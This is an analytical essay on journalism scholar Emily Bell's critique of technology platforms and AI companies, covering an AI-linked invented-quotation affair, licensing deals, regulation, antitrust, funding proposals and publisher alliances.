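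In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), Bell wrote about an invented quotation attributed to her. In March 2026 a Dutch freelance journalist, Menno van den Bos, had told the Tow Center about an article on the center's Journalism 2050 project, written by Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper NRC. Vandermeersch had attributed invented quotations to eight people, including Bell. She searched for where she might have said something "asinine" about "immersive knowledge", and Google's AI Overview led her to somebody else's speech, which quoted her on another subject. Van den Bos found invented quotations in 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 newsletter posts. Vandermeersch said he had relied on AI summaries and trusted them, and his employer, the publisher Mediahuis, suspended him. A few months earlier, CJR had found websites attributing invented remarks about Grokipedia, Musk's online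 encyclopedia, to Bell.

Bell traces the affair to what she calls the "original sin" of publishers' dealings with platforms, their haste to believe a technology company that says it is helping journalism. The link is rather loose, since no AI company made Vandermeersch publish quotations he had not checked, and Bell herself thought he should have accepted more of the blame in his apology. The case supports her warnings about accuracy better than her claims about power. It touches on dependence mainly through her quotation of the columnist Fintan O'Toole, who suspected that executives were exploring AI as a way to cut jobs. A newsroom that has cut the people who check copy will find it harder to give up the software.

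### Rivalry among AI companies

The AI market is more competitive than online advertising was when Google and Facebook dominated it, which complicates an argument about concentrated power. The lead changes within weeks. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and an OpenAI model was second.

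AI companies compete to buy news as well. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists deals that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta have signed with publishers. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, has contracts with OpenAI and with Meta, the latter worth up to $50 million a year. A publisher in that position can turn down one buyer and still sell to another, whereas few publishers could replace Facebook's traffic so easily.

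A company that builds the best model does not automatically gain the most readers. Google can show AI Overviews to everybody who already uses its search engine, and a publisher that loses visits as a result cannot recover them by signing with Anthropic. Refusing one product can also mean giving up another. At the time of the citation test, Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and its Bing search engine used the same crawler, so a publisher that blocked it would have disappeared from Bing too.

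Competition can even make things worse for publishers. In Bell's 2016 account, platforms brought stories inside their own apps because they were competing for users' time, and AI companies have a similar reason to answer a question fully and keep the user. Her complaint at Columbia was about five companies, so she was not claiming that any one of them had a monopoly. Competition improves the price for publishers with something valuable to sell, but it does not oblige any company to explain why an answer included one report and left out another.

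### Publishers that take the money

Licensing deals also pose a difficulty for Bell's argument, because they pay publishers for work that AI companies might otherwise take for nothing. Guardian Media Group, on whose board Bell sits, signed one with OpenAI on 14 February 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that ChatGPT would offer extended summaries of Guardian reporting, with attribution and links, and that the Guardian would introduce ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for organisations, across its business. Press Gazette reported that the deal included compensation, though OpenAI did not disclose a sum in its announcement. Keith Underwood, the Guardian group's chief financial and operating officer, said the deal reflected the value of the Guardian's journalism and would bring it new audiences.

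The Guardian gains payment and credit, but it also comes to depend on one company for some of its income, audience and tools. In 2026 the paper ran a column by the historian Rutger Bregman urging readers to quit ChatGPT. The New World's *The Guardian's hypocrisy over OpenAI* mocked the paper for this and quoted the former Observer journalist Carole Cadwalladr's charge of "rank hypocrisy". The article did not mention Bell. The column also counts in the Guardian's favour, since the paper published a call to boycott its own partner a year after signing the deal. One opinion piece is weak evidence against the fear that a deal will stop a newsroom from criticising its partner.

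In the Tow Center's 2025 test, AI tools did not reliably identify passages from publishers that the tools' makers had paid. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner, Hearst, had a deal with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT correctly identified only one of the Chronicle's ten passages and gave no web address for it. Time, which had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately, though no tool from either company got every passage right. Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, told the researchers that accuracy was the intention but that the companies had not promised perfection.

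Most publishers have no deal. A local outlet may be the only source of news for four counties, but one person told CJR it was unlikely to see any money because it did not have the email address of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The sums also vary widely between countries. OpenAI's deal with the publisher of the Times of India could be worth about $5 million a year, and its deal with the Indian Express Group about $3 million, according to Tobitt. The comparison with News Corp's deal is rough because the contracts and the buyer are different. But Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar's October 2026 update to the Tow Center's record of AI deals also reports "striking geographic inequities", according to CJR.

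Publishers can refuse and sue, and many have. More than 30 American local newspaper companies, with a combined 400 titles, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement, so suing can also be a way to get a better price. Some publishers sue one AI company while making a deal with another. CJR noted that the New York Times, for example, did this when it sued OpenAI and signed with a different company. Publishers have resisted more than Bell's account of dependence would suggest, though resisting is easiest for those that can afford lawyers.

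Nobody knows how long AI companies will keep paying publishers for licences. One executive in *Journalism Zero* wondered whether an AI company might eventually say, "Thank you, that's enough", once its models could imitate a publisher well enough to do without a licence. Meta stopped paying publishers for its News Tab when it lost interest in news.

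## What she wants done, and how her remedies changed

Bell believes that a few unaccountable companies control the distribution of news and that the market will not pay for enough reporting. Since 2016 she has wanted the companies restrained and more reporting funded, but she has changed her mind several times about who should do each.

| Date | What Bell asked for | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
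| March 2016 | Equal access to networks and transparent treatment of speech | Governments |
| February 2017 | An endowment of $4–5 billion for journalism | Technology companies |
| April 2018 | Regulation, and more civic media outside the free market | Governments, mainly |
| January 2019 | A pledge that platforms will favour good reporting | Facebook and its rivals |
| February 2021 | Help for local news, new public media, audits of platform data | The US Congress |
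| March 2023 | Regulation of ChatGPT | Governments |
| January 2026 | A public commitment to press freedom, or an end to dependence | Technology companies, or else publishers |

### Rules for the companies

In her 2016 speech, printed in the Columbia Journalism Review, Bell called for regulation to give all citizens equal access to the networks they need. She also wanted companies to treat public speech transparently, even if they could not treat it all equally. The demand for transparency is modest, because Facebook could go on ranking stories as it liked as long as outsiders could see how, and nobody would gain the power to overrule it.

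Two years later Bell told UnHerd that "only regulatory intervention" would stop the same companies from dominating whatever replaced the smartphone. She expected a period of reform like the one that followed the industrial revolution, but did not describe the rules. Her 2023 column on ChatGPT, *A fake news frenzy*, does not propose a particular rule either. A line above the text calls for regulation "now", while in the text she urges people to listen to experts who warn of harm.

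She went into more detail in February 2021, seven weeks after the attack on the Capitol, at a House subcommittee hearing on disinformation and extremism in the media. According to the House transcript, she asked Congress to press platforms to open their data to audits, so researchers could trace how a story spread and who saw it. She wanted to "positively regulate rather than negatively regulate", by which she meant changing incentives so good journalism does better. When a Republican member asked whether she supported government pressure on companies to remove legal content, she answered "No."

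Jonathan Turley, a law professor, argued against regulation at the same hearing. He asked who would be the arbiter of truth, and said the best protection against bad speech is more speech. Bell countered that an unregulated market favours bad actors, because ethics don't hold them back. She added that harassment silences some of the people "more speech" is supposed to include.

That answers Turley's faith in the market, but not his point about the law. He reminded the committee that in 1969 the Supreme Court let the government impose balance on broadcasters because channels were scarce. In 1974 it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers give space to people they had attacked. Much depends on whether a news feed is more like a television channel or a newspaper. Bell's argument suggests it is more like a newspaper, because she has said since 2014 that ranking stories is an editorial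 judgment. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned similarly that a platform's choices about its feed are protected expression. The better Bell's description fits Facebook, the harder it is for an American legislature to tell Facebook what to show. A law requiring platforms to disclose how they rank stories would probably stand a better chance in court than one requiring them to carry particular stories.

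The writer Cory Doctorow also wants large technology companies regulated, but he worries that the wrong rules will protect them. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Can we make Facebook and Google “democratic utilities”?* (2020), he argues that monopolies can afford high compliance costs that new competitors cannot. He was thinking of European laws that require platforms to moderate enormous numbers of posts. Transparency rules cost less to follow than these, and legislators can exempt small firms from the most expensive requirements. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, applies its heaviest duties only to services with more than 45 million users in the EU. In December 2025 the EU fined X €120 million for breaking the act's transparency rules, which are close to what Bell had asked for nearly ten years earlier.

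### What she has said about antitrust

Bell says little about antitrust for a critic of concentrated power. In 2016 she said that the antitrust laws Americans rely on "are failing", and that Britain's careful protection of a varied press "disappears at a stroke" when networks favour size. She did not call for a company to be broken up in those remarks, or in her 2017 endowment proposal, 2018 interview, 2021 testimony or 2023 column. She may have gone further in one of her many other columns. The title of her 2014 Oxford lecture, "Make-up or Break-up?", referred to journalism's relationship with Silicon Valley.

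In the 2018 interview she called Facebook's $1 billion purchase of Instagram a "genius" move that people had underestimated. Dipayan Ghosh, a former Facebook adviser, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the same purchase had helped the company reinforce a monopoly. He and his co-author Joshua Simons want governments to regulate Facebook and Google as public utilities, like railways and telephone companies. They think these may be natural monopolies, because each new user makes the service more valuable and harder for a small rival to match. If so, one of the pieces might grow dominant again after a break-up. Bell's remark about networks and size suggests that she sees the problem similarly, which may be why she asks for duties rather than smaller companies.

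Her 2021 evidence went to the communications subcommittee, not the antitrust one. In her written testimony, Bell (2021) blamed forty years of deregulation. She mentioned the 1987 end of the Fairness Doctrine, which had required broadcasters to present contrasting views, and the 2017 loosening of limits on local media ownership. She also cited research showing that Sinclair's local stations had moved to the right and towards national news. Ownership clearly matters to her, but she did not ask Congress to restore the doctrine or split up any company.

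Free-speech law is less of an obstacle to a break-up than to the rules she prefers, because a break-up changes who owns a service, not what it publishes. The Supreme Court decided in 1945, in a case against the Associated Press, that press freedom does not exempt a company from antitrust law. But a break-up would not pay for local reporters.

American courts have since been more willing to act than Bell's 2016 verdict implied. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that it had also illegally monopolised markets for the tools that publishers use to sell advertising space on their sites, the part of the business where Bell thinks the real damage to newspapers occurred. But in September 2025 Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because he thought AI companies had become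 serious competitors. A witness told the Senate Commerce Committee that the arrival of AI calls for stricter remedies instead, because AI relies on the information that a search monopoly controls. Google's AI Overviews support this argument, since they reach the public through Google's already dominant search engine.

### Money from the companies, and where it should go

In February 2017, a month after Donald Trump first took office, Bell turned to the technology companies for money. In Columbia Journalism Review's *How Mark Zuckerberg could really fix journalism* (2017), she proposed that the four or five leading companies each give $1 billion to an endowment for independent journalism, run by trustees. She had already ruled out the government, which she thought would give public service journalism only "adverse attention". Steven Waldman made a similar proposal in the New York Times on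 the same day. Fortune (2017) reported that he wanted technology's leaders to give 1 per cent of corporate profits for five years, enough for a fund of more than $4 billion.

Bell's model was the BBC, which she said the British government had established by royal charter in 1922. The BBC of 1922 was actually a private company owned by makers of radio equipment, and it became a public corporation under royal charter in 1927. This partly supports her case, because technology companies did pay for the beginnings of public service broadcasting. But a compulsory licence fee has sustained the BBC since then, so it is a better precedent for a tax than for a gift.

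If the endowment spent 4 or 5 per cent of its value a year, as American universities commonly do, it would pay out roughly $160 million to $250 million annually. By January 2019 Facebook and Google had each pledged $300 million to journalism over three years, or about $200 million a year between them. The endowment would therefore not have paid out much more than the companies' own schemes. Its advantage was that the funding would continue after the companies lost interest, and that they could not choose who received it.

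A writer on an LSE blog thought the endowment "wouldn't be a bad thing in itself", since journalism already relied on odd subsidies and tax breaks. Others objected to the source of the money. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Platform Patrons* (2018) argues that Google's and Facebook's funding is inseparable from their conflicts of interest, because both compete with the media for attention and advertising. The British journalist James Ball thought it wrong for technology companies to fund journalism at all, and saw "no injustice in much of the revenue we lost". Bell replied to him in Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook should treat the cause, not the symptoms, of journalism’s plight* (2019). She wrote that the two industries were by then so entangled that they could be kept apart only in theory. She still supported the endowment, but said smaller grants would be wasted unless the platforms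 guaranteed conditions in which good reporting could support itself financially.

By 2021 she had come to accept part of the objection. At the House hearing, Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, asked whether platforms should pay for the local stories they carry, as Australia was about to require. Bell said it was risky to tie news to "the patronage system of large technology companies". She suggested a hypothecated tax, whose proceeds go to a single purpose, but she did not get the chance to explain how it would work.

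The difference mattered later in Canada, which passed a payment law in June 2023. A law that charges platforms for carrying news gives them a reason to stop carrying it, and Meta had little use for news anyway. In August it began blocking news in Canada on Facebook and Instagram. Google kept carrying news and agreed to pay Canadian publishers C$100 million a year, but those publishers lost their audience on Meta's platforms.

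Meta could not avoid a tax on advertising in the same way, because advertising is its business. In 2019 Free Press, an American campaign group, proposed a small levy on targeted online advertising to pay for a Public Interest Media Endowment (Common Dreams, 2019). Because the money would go through a public fund, newsrooms would have no reason to please Facebook to get it. This seems to be the best version of Bell's idea, though it needs a government willing to impose the tax and defend it. Canada dropped a separate tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

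Bell wanted the money to do more than prop up existing newspapers. In 2017 she imagined a new public media organisation that would combine funding with technical expertise and share what it built with independent newsrooms everywhere. She called it a "fantasy" that journalism's health depends on the free market. In 2021 she told Congress that a quarter of local news outlets and half of local journalists' jobs had disappeared since 2004, and that more than 1,800 communities had no news source of their own. She asked for incentives for new kinds of local news ownership and a fresh look at what public broadcasting should be. Turley agreed that Congress could help revive local media, which makes this the least disputed of her proposals.

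Government funding is risky because it can be withdrawn. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion it had already approved for American public broadcasting. Money in an endowment with its own trustees would be harder for a government to take, which is a good argument for the structure she chose in 2017, whoever funds it. She may also have become less certain that the market has failed. The Columbia Journalism Review summary of a February 2026 episode of her podcast, published under her name and Heather Chaplin's, calls it "premature" to dismiss profitable models.

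### Why she gave up on Washington

In January 2026 Bell wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review that it was "no longer realistic" to expect American regulation or politics to bring about the transfer of wealth she had long argued for. She did not say that the transfer would be wrong, or that regulation was bound to fail in other countries. In Britain, for example, the competition regulator had gained new powers over Google's search business in October 2025.

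Bell begins the article at a conference in England in December 2025, where delegates learned that the EU had fined X. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, condemned the fine as an attack on Americans. Within hours, the delegates heard that the United States would refuse skilled-worker visas to people who had worked in fact-checking or content moderation. A US National Security Strategy that criticised Europe over free speech followed. Bell also points to Meta's decision a year earlier to stop supporting outside fact-checkers. She concludes that the US government now protects the companies from foreign regulators, while the companies adapt to its hostility to journalists.

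The alliance is less complete than she suggests. In 2025 Trump's Justice Department kept seeking to make Google sell Chrome, and the Federal Trade Commission took Meta to trial to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC lost that case in November. But an administration can sue a company at home while protecting it abroad, and a company being sued has an extra reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

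Trump sued the BBC over an edit that Bell calls embarrassing and misleading, though she thinks the suit lacks legal merit. She imagines him going on to declare foreign media a danger to national security and elections, and Apple and Google then receiving a request to remove the BBC's apps from their stores, or its channels from YouTube, worldwide. Bell asks whether companies that rely heavily on government contracts would refuse. If they complied, the BBC would lose much of its access to phones without a court ruling against it or a legislature passing a law.

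She does not claim that anyone has made such a request, but there are smaller precedents. Apple removed the New York Times's apps from its Chinese app store in December 2016 at the authorities' request. In October 2025 it removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after pressure from the US Justice Department. A worldwide ban on a major broadcaster would go much further, and even then the BBC would still have its website and transmitters.

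Turley had warned of much the same thing in 2021, after two Democrats on the committee wrote to cable and streaming companies with pointed questions about why they carried certain conservative channels. He objected that politicians should not do indirectly what they cannot do directly. He and Bell disagree about regulation, but her BBC scenario is an example of what worried him. It also raises a problem for her earlier proposals, because a government with more power over platforms would have more ways to pressure them.

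Bell ends the article by arguing that technology companies should publicly commit to supporting a free press at home and abroad if they believe their business depends on democracy. If they tolerate authoritarianism in order to do business, she argues, journalism should "peel away from its dependency" on them as quickly as it can.

Voluntary promises are a weak remedy for unaccountable power, because a company that answers to nobody can break them. In 2017 Bell could cite "the looming possibility of regulation" as a reason for companies to be generous, but by 2026 she no longer believed regulation was possible in the United States. An episode of her podcast, described by the Columbia Journalism Review (2025), also gave listeners reason to doubt such promises. In it, Natalia Antelava, who co-founded the news organisation Coda Story, discussed companies that professed support for a free press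 while courting its enemies. Practical help is more useful than a declaration, and Bell praises a legal support project for journalists that Microsoft backs. But if she is right about regulation, publishers have to prepare to leave the platforms.

### Publishers acting together, and news without the companies

In the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2026, Bell welcomed Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR), a new British alliance whose members then included the BBC, the Financial Times, the Daily Telegraph, Sky News and the Guardian. The members want safeguards for the use of AI and simpler licensing deals. An AI company can manage without any one of these publishers more easily than without all of them.

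SPUR's strength depends on how many publishers join, but Bell is unsure how far the alliance should grow. Her doubts about the Washington Post and CBS News lead her to suggest that it may have to separate publishers committed to protecting journalism from those aligned with "techno-authoritarianism". In 2017 she called Jeff Bezos's involvement in the Post "wholly beneficial" from a civic and journalistic point of view, but nine years later his ownership made her wonder whether SPUR should admit the paper.

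Such a test would be hard to apply fairly. Bell is concerned about owners whose wealth comes partly from AI, but the Guardian and the Financial Times both have contracts with OpenAI. Turning American publishers away would also leave AI companies plenty of other English-language news to license. And if the members agreed on prices as well as standards, they could face problems under competition law. *Congress Can't Help Journalism Unless it Confronts the Power of Big Tech* (Free Press, 2021) describes how American publishers sought an exemption for joint bargaining that year. Lobbyists for Rupert Murdoch's News Corp supported the bill to grant it, which suggests that the largest publishers expected to benefit.

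On 8 October 2026 Bell and Chaplin released an episode about The Atlas, a monthly newspaper distributed as a PDF, which the Columbia Journalism Review describes as an attempt to imagine journalism "beyond the reach of Silicon Valley". Once readers have the file, no platform can rank it lower or replace it with a summary. But new readers have to hear about it somewhere, and Bell doubted in 2018 that publishers could draw people away from their usual apps. A monthly can survive on a few committed readers, but a local newspaper cannot wait for people to download it when it needs to warn a whole town about a flood.
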